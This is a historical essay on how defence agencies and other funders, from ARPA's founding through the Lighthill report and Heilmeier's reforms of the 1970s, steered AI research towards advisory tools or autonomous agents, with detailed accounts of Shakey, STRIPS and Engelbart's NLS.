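# How Funders Steered AI Research Towards Tools or Autonomous Agents, 1958–2026

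## Tools, agents and the ways a funder can steer research

Since 1958, defence agencies, companies, governments and investors have paid for research on artificial intelligence (AI), and the systems they bought are broadly either tools or agents. A tool gives a person information, advice or a product, and the person decides and acts. An agent takes a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out with little or no approval along the way. Tools and agents differ in who decides and who acts, though their software may be much the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast a financial program that can only recommend trades with one that executes them, and a medical program that suggests a diagnosis to a physician with one that administers the treatment through connected devices.

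Many systems fall between tools and agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes agency as a scale on which each higher level needs less input from the user. A system's autonomy is its position on that scale, meaning how much it does between human decisions.

### Autonomy and generality

The phrase "narrow tools or general agents" conflates autonomy with generality, the range of tasks a system can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the two separately, each from 0 to 5. At autonomy level A.1, a system performs a single automated task and a person directly oversees everything else. At A.3 it does most of the work but needs human input for critical decisions, and at A.5 it needs no oversight. At generality level G.1, a system has mastered one task. At G.3 it is competent in several domains that require different mental abilities, and at G.5 it can do everything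 the human mind can do. Four systems show that autonomy and generality can vary independently.

| System | Sort | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s | Narrow tool | About A.1 | About G.1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | Narrow agent | A.4 | G.2 |
| ChatGPT in its first version, 2022 | General tool | A.2 | G.3 |
| Personal agent of 2026 | General agent | A.3 or higher | G.3 or higher |

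Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored the car and ChatGPT themselves, and the other two placements follow from their definitions. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists. It suggested treatments for infections and left the prescription to the doctor. *ARPA and SCI*, an online essay on American defence research in AI, quotes a figure of twenty person-years for MYCIN's 475 rules, which helps to explain why the program stayed in one area of medicine. The Waymo car makes its own decisions in traffic but can only drive. ChatGPT could write about almost anything, but it could not act online, so it affected the world only through the people who read its answers. A personal agent of 2026 covers a similar range of subjects and also sends messages and makes purchases. The most similar system that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access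 to a browser and other software, which they placed at A.3 and G.3.

Researchers disagree about whether the two scales are independent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that an influential 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues ties them together, with higher levels of autonomy arriving as systems become more general. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead call autonomy a design decision. They imagine one agent whose model, software and request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same while the user's role changes between operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and has the agent suggest search terms and summarise reports on demand, whereas a consultant comments on the work of an agent that draws up the plan and does the reading itself.

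Both views are partly right, because autonomy mostly depends on capability, and not the reverse. Developers can always make a capable system stop and ask, but they cannot safely let a weak one run alone except, as Feng and colleagues point out, on simple and well-defined tasks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies this idea in a scheme for organisations that use agents. It rates what an agent is technically able to do on one scale and what it may do on another, and each level of ability sets a ceiling on permission. Similarly, a funder can order a tool from research that would also support an agent, but it cannot order an agent that the research will not support. The 2012 Tool AI proposal relies on this freedom to choose a tool, since it would combine great capability with very little autonomy.

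### What a funder controls

The United States founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite. It became the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1972. Its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) opened in 1962 under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped paying for, describes IPTO as a main source of money for American computing research through most of the 1960s and 1970s. DARPA has no laboratories of its own and pays universities and companies to do the research. Programme managers make many of the funding choices. They typically come from the research community for a few years, take charge of a budget and look for people worth spending it on. In 1981 DARPA had 147 staff, about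 half of them programme managers, and a budget of about $7.7 million per manager.

Such a funder has six main levers. The least precise is total funding, which affects how many people work in a field but has little effect on what they do there. Funding can also grow while control over the work shrinks. Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, quotes the programme manager Paul Losleben, who had twice his earlier budget but felt he was accomplishing less because he had lost the freedom to define the work with researchers.

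A funder can steer research far more precisely by naming the application. A pilot closing on an enemy aircraft cannot wait minutes for advice, so a funder who asks for a cockpit assistant is also asking for software that answers at once. The application often determines, before any research begins, whether the result will advise or act. Work on machine vision could go into a program that points out vehicles in a photograph to an analyst or into a robot that steers by its camera, so a funder who names the robot is asking for an agent.

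The choice of institution matters because companies tend to want marketable results within three to five years, by Roland and Shiman's estimate, while university researchers have more room for long-term ideas. When Robert Cooper became DARPA's director in 1981, about half of the agency's money went to industry, compared with 80 per cent or more at NASA, where he had run a research centre. IPTO's managers had long been able to phone a researcher and agree on a project's outline before receiving a proposal. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 put many more contracts out to bid and limited those conversations. Gilliam's account suggests that the Act left managers with less power to pick a group and shape its plans.

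Milestones and benchmarks set what a project must achieve and by when. They give early warning of failure, but a contractor can focus on meeting them and neglect their purpose. According to Gilliam, the main contractor on the Autonomous Land Vehicle, DARPA's robot vehicle of the 1980s, looked for ways to meet the benchmarks with as little new technology as possible.

A funder can also demand a paying user, an armed service or company that will take over the result and maintain it. DARPA calls this handover "transition". The demand gives the buyer something close to a veto. If the buyer refuses, the funder must either drop the work or develop it further alone. DARPA built stealth prototypes itself after it failed to interest the services. Cooper complained that the services and private companies preferred to wait until DARPA had paid for the expensive development and removed the risk.

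Finally, a funder can cancel a project. This is easier when contracts come in stages. DARPA split its 1980s computer vision programme into two phases partly so that it could drop a weak contractor after two years.

### Technology pull and technology push

Technology pull means funding a demanding application so that its needs force progress in the research it depends on. Under *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's plan for a programme to build machine intelligence, military applications would create requirements for vision, speech and expert systems. Those functions would require new computer architectures, which would require better chips. In technology push, the funder pays for chips, architectures and methods on their own merits, as a technology base for many applications, and expects uses to follow.

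Cooper favoured pull, and Robert Kahn, who directed IPTO from 1979 to 1985, favoured push. Cooper argued that a patron needs some measure of success. Without a named application and a date, he thought, nobody in Congress could judge whether $600 million or $700 million was the right amount, or why computing deserved it more than some other field. Kahn accepted applications but objected to promising them in advance. He liked to say that Lewis and Clark, the explorers who crossed the American West in the early 1800s, would not have needed to make the trip if they had known what they would find. Roland and Shiman add that pull can slow the whole field, because researchers who must hit one exact target can use up their time and money on staying in line with it.

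Pull funding gives a funder much more say than push funding over whether research leads to tools or agents. Push-funded research may lead to either, and whoever turns it into a product decides which, perhaps years later and with someone else's money.

### Telling steering from coincidence

A funder that cancels an agent and keeps a tool may prefer tools, or may only have kept the project that worked better. In a hypothetical case, an army agency pays for two projects at a medical supply depot. One is a robot that collects medicines from the shelves and delivers them, and the other is a program that tells a clerk where each medicine is and when to reorder. After three years the agency cancels the robot, which brought the wrong medicine on one trip in ten, and keeps the program, which was wrong once in a hundred times. An agency that only wanted a working depot, and had no opinion about tools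 and agents, would have made the same decision. Real cancellations are hard to interpret for the same reason, and four questions help.

Evidence that a funder steered research is stronger if the funder's records state the preference before the work changed. A memorandum from before the trials, insisting that clerks keep the decision, would be strong evidence, while the same memorandum written afterwards might only be an attempt to excuse a failure. DARPA's 1983 plan meets this standard for technology pull because it set out the method at the start. But funding documents are also written to win support. IPTO sometimes rewrote the budgets of its favoured universities in terms that Congress wanted to hear. *ARPA and SCI* repeats an exchange from Roland and Shiman's research, in which the historians asked DARPA veterans to name one Strategic Computing document that they could accept at face value,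 and the veterans could not think of any. A stated preference therefore needs support from contracts and budgets.

Changes in how a funder divides its budget are most informative when the total is flat, because a growing budget can pay for more of everything. In the early 1970s IPTO spent about 60 per cent of its funds on basic research and 40 per cent on applied. In the second half of the decade those shares roughly reversed, and the total was flat for part of that time. A shortage of money cannot explain the reversal, so it is good evidence that somebody steered the research, though not necessarily towards tools, since applied research can produce an advisory program or a robot.

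A rough way to judge a funder's influence is to see whether other funders continued the same work. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how IBM and AT&T began small AI programmes in the 1950s, then cut them back and turned to practical topics such as speech recognition when they realised that fundamental work might not lead to a product for more than a decade. Federal agencies, chiefly DARPA, also dropped some lines of work but kept investing heavily in the field. All of these funders faced the same scientific obstacles, so the difference suggests that their aims and patience affected what they supported. Such comparisons are scarce in American universities, where federal agencies have supplied roughly 70 per cent of computer science research money since 1973. They can also mislead if made too early, because decades may pass between research and the products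 that use it, as the National Research Council notes, and a cancelled project that looks like a failure may turn out to have been ahead of its time.

The hardest question is whether technical difficulty can explain the result equally well. *ARPA and SCI* argues that it can for much of DARPA's AI work in the 1980s. In its account, expert systems and autonomous robots fell short because the problems were hard or needed computing power that did not yet exist, and different managers would have made little difference. Roland and Shiman give more weight to people and politics, though they too look for causes in both the technology and its setting. A funder can still steer research when the problems are hard, because it decides how much failure to tolerate and for how long. At the imaginary depot, if no robot then available anywhere could do better than one wrong delivery in ten, the error rate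 would be enough to explain the cancellation, and even an early memorandum in favour of clerks would not show that the preference had caused it.

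## Broad defence grants pay for interactive aids and a mobile robot, 1958–1969

Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, two years before he became the first head of IPTO. Computers of the time could only follow procedures that somebody had worked out in advance. Licklider wanted them to help while a person was still defining the problem, and to respond quickly enough to affect a decision in progress.

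He based part of his case on a record of his own working hours in 1957. He had spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think: looking for information, plotting graphs and converting figures. Once, he spent several hours making the results of six experiments comparable, then learned what he wanted to know in a few seconds. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested that machines could do most of this time-consuming preparation and leave the thinking to people.

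Under Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle rare situations that no program covered. Computers would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. They might also make simple evaluations of a proposed course of action, where the statistics were good enough. The computer would still be a tool, though a more active one than any computer user had in 1960. Licklider contrasted this arrangement with large control systems that engineers had meant to automate fully, where the remaining operators mainly did the jobs that had proved too hard to automate.

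Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last for ever. He thought machines might well eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much military problem solving before 1980. Licklider said this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. His paper therefore gave funders a reason to pay for tools first without arguing against funding agents.

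### Command and control as a reason for broad grants

Command and control is the military term for collecting information, making decisions and directing forces. Licklider's 1960 paper includes an example of how badly computers then served it. A commander formulates a problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, when the battle is already over, the computer produces a 20-foot sheet of numbers that only suggests a tactic to simulate.

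At IPTO, Licklider treated AI as part of a general charter for computers, command and control. According to the National Research Council, he argued in 1964 that AI was central to ARPA's mission because advanced command-and-control systems would depend on it. Almost any computing research could qualify under this argument. IPTO paid for work on problem solving, human language, pattern recognition, theorem proving, computer graphics, "intelligent automata", drawing tablets and hand-eye coordination. The same justification covered both the subjects that pointed towards tools and those that pointed towards agents.

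The terms could be loose, as they were for Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The project worked mainly on time-sharing, in which one computer switches rapidly between many users so that each can work with it directly. Licklider had listed time-sharing among the requirements for his human-computer partnership, because a large computer was too fast and too expensive to wait for one person. Project MAC had about $2.3 million a year and gave roughly a third of it, about $770,000, to AI research with few specific objectives. MIT's AI project had started in 1957 with a room, two programmers, a secretary, a keypunch machine and some graduate students whom a military-funded laboratory was already supporting.

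Other laboratories grew in the same way. IPTO raised Stanford University's allocation in 1965, which paid for better computers and five large AI projects. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA awarded such money without formal competitive review or any promise of particular results. He also describes close ties between ARPA and the researchers it funded. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA, sent MIT a great deal of money, and later returned there to run Project MAC. In these grants ARPA steered research mainly by choosing researchers it trusted, and made little use of milestones, named applications or paying users.

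### Engelbart's tools for thinking

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California, used ARPA money for both a tool and an agent. The engineer Douglas Engelbart led the work on the tool. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research had supported his 1962 report on "augmenting human intellect", by which he meant raising a person's ability to understand and solve complex problems. ARPA began supporting the work in 1963. NASA and the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force research centre in New York State, later sponsored it too.

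Engelbart's group built the oN-Line System, or NLS. Its users wrote and rearranged documents on a screen, followed links between passages and collapsed long texts to their headings. Two people at separate terminals could look at the same document while they talked. The group invented the computer mouse, and NASA paid for experiments that compared it with light pens, joysticks and other pointing devices. Engelbart demonstrated the system at a conference in San Francisco in December 1968.

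NLS was a general tool that people could use for any subject they could write about, but it had almost no autonomy. It carried out one command and waited for the next. Engelbart wanted to improve the user's reasoning, so a system that solved problems while the user was away would not have served his purpose.

### Shakey, a robot that made its own plans

SRI's agent was a wheeled robot nicknamed Shakey because it shook when it moved. Charles Rosen, who led SRI's machine learning group, drafted a proposal for an intelligent robot in 1964, according to DARPA's *Shakey the Robot*. The online history *Shakey* reproduces part of a formal version from December 1965, titled "Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance". The proposal's long-range goal was to build machines for "gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment" between 1970 and 1980.

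ARPA sponsored the Shakey project from 1966 to 1972 through contracts with the Rome Air Development Center, NASA and the Army Research Office. Three of Engelbart's sponsors therefore also paid for Shakey. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), an edited collection of the project's technical reports, shows how the machine worked. In 1966 the team set out to build an automaton that could "function independently in realistic environments" and solve incompletely specified problems by creating its own intermediate goals. They kept the mechanics simple to concentrate on the programs. A first version ran in 1969, and a much more capable one, which the book describes, ran in 1971.

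The vehicle carried a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors called cat-whiskers, and a radio link connected it to computers elsewhere in the building. It operated in a set of rooms with flat floors, containing boxes and wedges. The team painted these objects plain red, grey or white and arranged the lighting to remove most shadows.

All the programs shared one model of this world, a list of statements in formal logic. A statement might give the two rooms a door joined, the coordinates of a box, or how far off the robot's estimate of its own position could be. The model for one set of experiments began with 170 statements, which was large for an automatic problem solver of the time.

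To update the model from a camera image, Shakey used small programs that each answered one question. The program for locating a box worked as follows:

1. It looked up the box's approximate position in the model, aimed the camera there and took a picture.
2. It calculated where the wall should meet the floor and erased everything above that line, which removed door frames and other distractions.
3. It divided the rest of the picture into regions and identified the floor by its area, shape, brightness and position.
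4. It chose the regions next to the floor that were most likely to be faces of the box, and traced the edge where they met the floor to find the box's lower corners.
5. Since those corners had to be resting on the floor, it could convert their positions in the picture into positions in the room, and it entered these in the model.

This was quicker and more reliable than analysing the whole scene, but it worked only if the model was already roughly right. Even simple checks could fail. When the team first ran a program to detect obstacles in the robot's path, the texture of the floor tiles set off false alarms.

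### A STRIPS plan in full

The planning program was STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. It represented each action the robot could take in three parts. The preconditions were statements that had to be true before the action, the delete list held statements the action would make false, and the add list held statements it would make true. STRIPS could use these lists to work out the state of the world after an action without moving the robot.

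In a small example from Nilsson's collection, the robot is in room R1 and a box, BOX1, is in room R2. Door D1 connects the two rooms, and another door leads from R2 to a third room. The goal is to have a box in R1, and two actions are available.

| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU: go through door d from room a to room b | The robot is in a; d connects a and b | The robot's old room | The robot is in b |
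| PUSHTHRU: push object x through door d from room a to room b | The robot and x are both in a; d connects a and b | The old rooms of the robot and x | The robot and x are both in b |

STRIPS works backwards from the goal until it reaches an action that the robot can take at once, and then works forwards:

1. It tries to prove from the model that there is a box in R1. The proof fails, but it would succeed if the model contained the statement "BOX1 is in R1".
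2. It searches the add lists for an action that could supply this statement and finds PUSHTHRU, with BOX1 as the object and R1 as the destination.
3. It takes the preconditions of PUSHTHRU as a new goal. The box is in R2 and D1 connects R2 to R1, so only one statement is missing: "the robot is in R2".
4. It searches the add lists again and finds that GOTHRU can supply the missing statement. The preconditions of GOTHRU are already true, because the robot is in R1 and D1 leads from R1 to R2.
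5. It applies GOTHRU to the model. It deletes "the robot is in R1" and adds "the robot is in R2".
6. All the preconditions of PUSHTHRU are now true, so STRIPS applies that action too. It deletes the statements that put the robot and BOX1 in R2 and adds statements that put both in R1.
7. It tries the original proof again, and this time the proof succeeds.

The finished plan is GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) followed by PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1). The person who set the task mentioned neither the door nor the trip to the other room. STRIPS worked these out from the goal and its descriptions of the two actions. In larger problems, several actions might supply a missing statement, and STRIPS had to search through them.

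### Finding a route and recovering from surprises

A plan of this kind does not specify how to cross a room, so Shakey had a separate route-finding program, which treated every object as a circle. If a straight line to the destination was clear, the robot took it. Otherwise the program drew lines from both the robot and the destination that just touched the sides of the first obstacle. The points where these lines crossed became possible turning points, and the program repeated the check for each one. It accepted the route with the fewest straight sections, even if another route was shorter, to save both computing and travelling time.

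A program called PLANEX carried out the plan. After each action, it looked for the latest step from which the rest of the plan could still reach the goal. In the example above, if the robot had failed to get through the door, PLANEX would have run GOTHRU again. If the robot had started in R2, PLANEX would have gone straight to the push. The programs for individual actions could also retry after an error, normally up to three times, before returning control to the program above them.

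The team filmed a harder test, in which they typed an instruction in English to block a certain doorway with a certain box. STRIPS produced a five-step plan: go to a first door, pass through it into a middle room, go to a second door, pass through it into the room with the box, and push the box into place. While the robot was on its way, the experimenters put another box in front of the second door. The camera programs found the obstacle, measured it and added it to the model. STRIPS had stored the plan with blanks for the rooms and doors, so PLANEX could carry out the same five steps through a different room, without human intervention or a new plan from STRIPS. When the team next asked for the obstructed door to be cleared, STRIPS reused the first four steps of the stored plan.

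Shakey needed no human decisions between receiving a typed instruction and finishing the job, so its autonomy was high, but its generality was very low. Popular accounts exaggerated both. In 1970, *Life* magazine claimed that the robot moved at about four miles an hour and, with the right equipment, could work on the Moon for months without instructions from Earth. SRI wrote in its own report that the robot moved very slowly, and described the project's first step towards general vision as "very small indeed".

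### Whether ARPA preferred tools or agents

The reconnaissance mission looks like evidence that the military wanted an agent, because a machine that collects information where no person can safely go must do much of its work without help. In IEEE Spectrum's *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone*, Nils Nilsson of the Shakey team recalls that somebody had thought of dropping the robot on a road in China to count tanks.

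The idea seems to have come at least partly from the researchers. The Air Force centre's request for a proposal is dated 14 December 1965 and SRI's reply 22 December, but earlier drafts go back to January. The 1966 statement of goals left out reconnaissance. Officials also played an active part. Nilsson thanks Ruth Davis, a senior official in defence research, for having the vision to start this and other robotics projects.

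Historians disagree about how much freedom researchers generally had. The National Research Council reports that for the first 10 to 15 years of ARPA funding, leading figures such as John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Allen Newell could regard their institutions' work as "essentially unfettered" by immediate applications. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, considers this "free rein" the indispensable part of ARPA's contribution to AI. Haigh tends to agree, calling the founders of AI "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War military spending to their own obsessions. Minsky reportedly thought defence money less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been.

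Other scholars, whose work is summarised in Communications of the ACM, argue that the military shaped the research agenda itself. In *The Closed World*, Paul Edwards argues that ARPA drew AI into an attempt to protect the United States with high technology, and that concern with command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's idea of interactive computing. Yarden Katz goes further and describes AI's whole history as service to militarism, American imperialism and capitalism. On this view, even a researcher who chose every project freely could be working in a field that was that large only because the armed forces had a use for it.

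Licklider's paper uses a battle to explain why computers must respond quickly and takes its forecast from an Air Force study, which gives Edwards some support. But its most detailed evidence concerns a scientist plotting graphs, and an interactive computer would have been as useful to that scientist as to a general. The military's needs partly explain why ARPA paid for computing at all and why it valued quick interaction, but they explain much less about why one group at SRI built a document system and another built a robot. The two groups had the same employer and largely the same sponsors, so the interests of Engelbart and Rosen explain that difference better.

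ARPA probably had no settled preference between tools and agents in the 1960s. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) traces two lines of work back to that decade, one on mobile machines and the other on partners for intellectual tasks, and presents the agency as committed to both. It was written with hindsight and may make the early grants look more deliberate than they were. Still, the pattern fits Licklider's view that partnership would come first and independent machines later. ARPA could also afford to fund both, so its spending in these years cannot show which it would have given up.

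## Demands for usable results move money from robots to advisory systems, 1969–1980

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Department of Defense from supporting basic research unless the research had "direct and apparent" use for a specific military function or operation. The amendment passed during the Vietnam War, as public concern grew that the military dominated university science. According to the National Research Council, some defence support for basic research fell quickly, and the amendment often pushed research towards applications.

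The amendment was neutral between tools and agents, since either could serve a specific military function.

IPTO was also beginning to manage AI more closely. Lawrence Roberts became its director in 1969 and gave AI a formal programme with its own subprogrammes. Much of the earlier AI money had been part of larger projects such as Project MAC, but now IPTO had to justify a separate budget line to the Pentagon, the administration and Congress. Funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford barely fell, but ARPA wanted more interim reports from them and more tangible results.

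### Lighthill's case against general-purpose robots

Britain's Science Research Council, the country's main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it early in 1973 with several replies. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the survey and the replies. Lighthill divided AI into three categories.

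| Category | Aim | Examples | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Advanced automation | To replace people with machines for specific purposes | Reading printed characters, assembling products, working out chemical structures, exploring hostile environments | Some respectable results, but fewer than researchers had hoped for |
| B: Building robots | To mimic human abilities, and so connect A with C | Hand-eye machines, chess programs, a program that conversed about toy blocks | The most disappointing work, with no convincing reason for doing it |
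| C: Computer-based study of the nervous system | To explain how brains and minds work | Models of the visual cortex, memory and language | Some respectable results, mainly in psychology |

Lighthill used the word "robot" unusually broadly, for any device or program that mimicked human functions without replacing people in useful work. A chess program therefore counted as a robot, but a useful factory machine did not. Under this definition, building robots could be justified only by its contributions to automation or brain science, and he thought it had contributed little to either.

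Lighthill's main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has *n* choices at each step and a problem takes *r* steps, there are *n*<sup>*r*</sup> possible sequences to search. With ten choices at each step, six steps give a million sequences and twelve give a trillion. A computer a thousand times faster would get only three steps further in the same time. He concluded that programs succeeded when programmers reduced the search by supplying a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. A robot with common sense would need such knowledge about nearly everything. He was also discouraged that laboratories were struggling to achieve the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn.

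Lighthill objected to generality and to research without a practical or scientific purpose, but not to machines that act on their own. He admired an automatic landing system for aircraft, a narrow agent in the terms used earlier. It outperformed human pilots, and the British regulator had demanded a failure rate below one in ten million. He classed machines for hostile environments as automation, and considered factory assembly one of automation's most promising areas.

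Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, connects this view to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Agar also shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, so his review was less independent than it appeared. According to Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, the council commissioned the review in response to a years-long quarrel about the aims of the field among senior staff at Edinburgh, the country's longest-established AI centre.

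### The researchers' replies

Most critics argued that Lighthill had left out the central work of the field. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, proposed that B should stand for "basic" research into the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour, wherever they occur. McCarthy similarly argued in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the main task was to study how to represent information and solve problems, independently of any application and of how animals do it. Donald Michie, who led Edinburgh's robot work, compared a laboratory robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics and do not expect to carry passengers.

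Sutherland also said that such research needed real machines, because people who describe a scene to a computer have already done much of the hard work of interpreting it. Researchers did not discover how messy ordinary images were until they connected cameras to their programs.

McCarthy replied that the landing system worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position relative to a straight, clear runway. He argued that a system would need AI to land on an unprepared dirt strip that it had to find by sight and that might have cows or potholes on it. He admitted that AI was not nearly ready to drive a car in an uncontrolled environment, which was harder still.

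The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, however, accepted most of Lighthill's conclusions and doubted that there were many general principles of intelligence to find. Sutherland thought much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and advised against spending a sum such as £1 million on it at once. McCarthy himself said AI had been "only moderately successful" so far.

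The critics were more convincing about classification, because Lighthill defined category B in a way that ruled out its having aims of its own. His case on feasibility was stronger, since nobody who replied could point to a general-purpose robot that was close to doing useful work.

### What happened to Edinburgh's robots

The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* describes Freddy II, Edinburgh's best-known robot, as having a heavy arm hung from an overhead frame, two cameras and a table that moved beneath them. A 1973 film listed in the university's *Robot memories* shows it finding, sorting and assembling the parts of a toy ship and a toy car. This was a small version of the automated assembly that Lighthill had singled out as promising. Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked to see the robot work when he visited Edinburgh.

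After reviewing its AI research, the university reorganised it in 1974, creating a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and moving Michie's work into a separate unit. Over the next decade, Howe writes, the department concentrated on automated reasoning, models of thinking, children's learning and the theory of computation. Robotics continued on a smaller scale. National Museums Scotland dates the development of Freddy II to 1973–1976, and Edinburgh researchers published papers on RAPT, a language for describing assembly tasks to robots, in 1978 and 1983. Robotics became one of the department's main subjects again after 1983, when a new government programme brought in money.

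Edinburgh is a poor test of whether the council preferred tools, because the personal conflict also affected what happened there. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his survey had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". The loss of confidence also extended well beyond robots. Chilton Computing describes a collapse of faith in AI that lasted almost ten years among British academics and funders.

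### SRI replaces the robot with a human apprentice

The National Research Council reports that Lighthill's survey prompted the US Department of Defense to set up a panel on DARPA's AI work, and that the survey and the panel's review led DARPA to move money out of robotics. The change hurt SRI in particular, because it had committed heavily to robots with Shakey.

However, SRI had begun to change direction before the survey was published. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Hart, Fikes and colleagues (1972) planned a "computer-based consultant", an expert system that would guide a human apprentice in checking and repairing electromechanical equipment at a workbench. They aimed to demonstrate it in 1978, after five years of work.

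The consultant needed much of the same research as Shakey. The team listed five problem areas: modelling, planning and problem-solving, machine vision, communication in ordinary language, and combining the parts into one system. A planner such as STRIPS could work out the order in which to remove the parts of a pump, just as it had worked out a route through doors. The consultant would then tell the apprentice what to do next, whereas Shakey would have sent a command to its own motors. SRI could therefore turn an agent into a tool without abandoning most of its research, and leaving the physical work to a person removed one of the hardest engineering problems.

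There is less evidence of what ARPA wanted. Hart and colleagues described the consultant as a goal they had set themselves to focus the research, and their summary mentions no request from ARPA. The Mansfield Amendment gave them a good reason to choose a task with an obvious military use. By 1975 the head of IPTO certainly wanted such a system, since his first example of what AI should do for defence was to guide poorly trained maintenance workers through repairs to complex equipment. His example closely matches SRI's plan, but it came three years later, so ARPA could as easily have adopted SRI's idea as asked SRI to pursue it.

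### Heilmeier asks who will pay

By 1975, Licklider had returned to IPTO for a second term as its head. DARPA's new director, George Heilmeier, had managed research at the electronics company RCA and then held a senior post in the Pentagon, where he heard many complaints about IPTO. Licklider's *Easter Message* (1975), sent to leading researchers on 2 April, describes his disagreement with Heilmeier in detail.

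Licklider took for granted that computers which understood speech and language would transform military work. Heilmeier wanted to know who in the Department of Defense needed a piece of research and would fund it now. He criticised the speech and image programmes because no armed service had agreed to take over the results. He also asked the offices that might use IPTO's work what they thought of it.

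The agency had already spent so much on AI that his question was hard to avoid. Licklider wrote that it had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research in over ten years, while notes filed with the message put its investment in AI above $35 million. Both figures are minimums, so both could be true, but neither comes with a breakdown. When officials asked what national defence had gained from this money, most people answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". IPTO pointed to time-sharing, programming techniques and expert systems that matched human specialists. Licklider thought these examples did not answer the officials' real question, "where are the intelligent weapon systems?" He added that they could understand the value of intelligent support systems but thought mainly about weapons.

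Heilmeier's own list of what IPTO could usefully do was more modest:

- read Morse code through noise and other signals
- pick out key words in a stream of speech
- develop systems that understand speech, if the military had a clear use for them
- solve the department's problems with software
- make a real contribution to command and control
- help another DARPA office with sonar

None of these items required a robot. Reading Morse code, spotting words and interpreting sonar would give information to a person. Licklider's list was similar in this respect. It included automatic interpretation of photographs and natural speech, as well as the repair adviser. The two men disagreed about how soon research should pay off and whether it needed a buyer from the start, but they hardly disagreed about whether to build tools or agents.

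The instructions became specific on the Monday after Easter. DARPA would stop funding AI as an open-ended stream of research. IPTO was to redirect most of the work to testing what AI could already do for real defence needs, and to ask other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, to take on more of the basic research. Some contracts would get extensions of perhaps six months during the change. The total AI budget would stay the same for the time being, but it now also had to cover applications. Heilmeier had not yet fixed how the budget would be divided, though Licklider expected him to do so if IPTO moved too slowly.

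This is unusually good evidence that a funder steered research, because the order came before the change and the budget was level. It fits the reversal of IPTO's basic and applied shares in the later 1970s. Licklider was trying to rally his contractors, so his account is not neutral, but he also conceded that the AI field had probably been too inward-looking. He proposed that IPTO add an engineering wing to connect university groups with users. Skinner views Heilmeier more favorably, as a mediator who worked effectively with AI's leaders to protect research while satisfying the Pentagon.

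### Speech research ends in a disputed test

Heilmeier had inherited one programme with a clear target, Speech Understanding Research, which Roberts had started in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Roberts wanted a computer that could follow continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more.

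The National Research Council describes several competing systems. Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two, HARPY and HEARSAY-I, and the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated another. Nobody tested the system that SRI built with the System Development Corporation. HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had settled the details of the test when the programme began. Researchers and officials argued about how the tests had been run, and some DARPA managers believed that the programme had failed. DARPA ended the programme without paying for the second five years.

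The disagreement shows how much a milestone depends on the test behind it. The difficulty of meeting a 1,000-word target depends on how similar the words are, how many sentences the subject allows and how many errors count as failure. DARPA learned from this, and when it returned to speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance.

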